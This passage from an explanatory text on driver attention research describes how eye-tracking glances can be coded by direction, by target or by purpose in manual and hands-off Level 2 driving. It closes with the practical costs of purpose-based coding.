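A forward look may also mean different things with the system on and off. People steering a car use their eyes to guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, explains that automatic steering breaks this link, and cites earlier work in which drivers then looked further ahead. Coders record "forward" in both cases, so two drivers with equal eyes-off-road time could be taking in different things, one the lane just ahead and the other distant traffic.

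Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, propose coding what a glance is for. Their example is a driver about to go straight across a main road, who looks right and happens to look at a cyclist riding away from the junction:

| Coding by | Label for the glance | What the coder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | To the right, or away from forward | Where "forward" is |
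| Target | Cyclist | The view outside the car |
| Purpose | Checking for traffic from the right | The view, the traffic rules and the driver's route |

This driver needs to make the check even though the cyclist doesn't matter to them, and they must also check the left. Coding by purpose means listing the places the driver needs to check and counting the ones they neglected. Once a driver has checked them all, a look at the radio does not count against them. At Anderson and colleagues' junctions, this method would distinguish a driver who checked the side road and then looked at the screen from one who only looked at the screen.

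Purpose coding takes more work per minute of video, and coders must judge intentions they cannot see, so researchers need to write the rules in advance and test whether coders agree. Ahlström and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to decide how much looking is enough, or when peripheral vision will do. They recommend combining gaze with other measures, such as asking drivers to think aloud or briefly blocking their view to find out how much they need to see. Both methods interfere with ordinary driving, and blocking the view would be too risky with volunteers driving to work.
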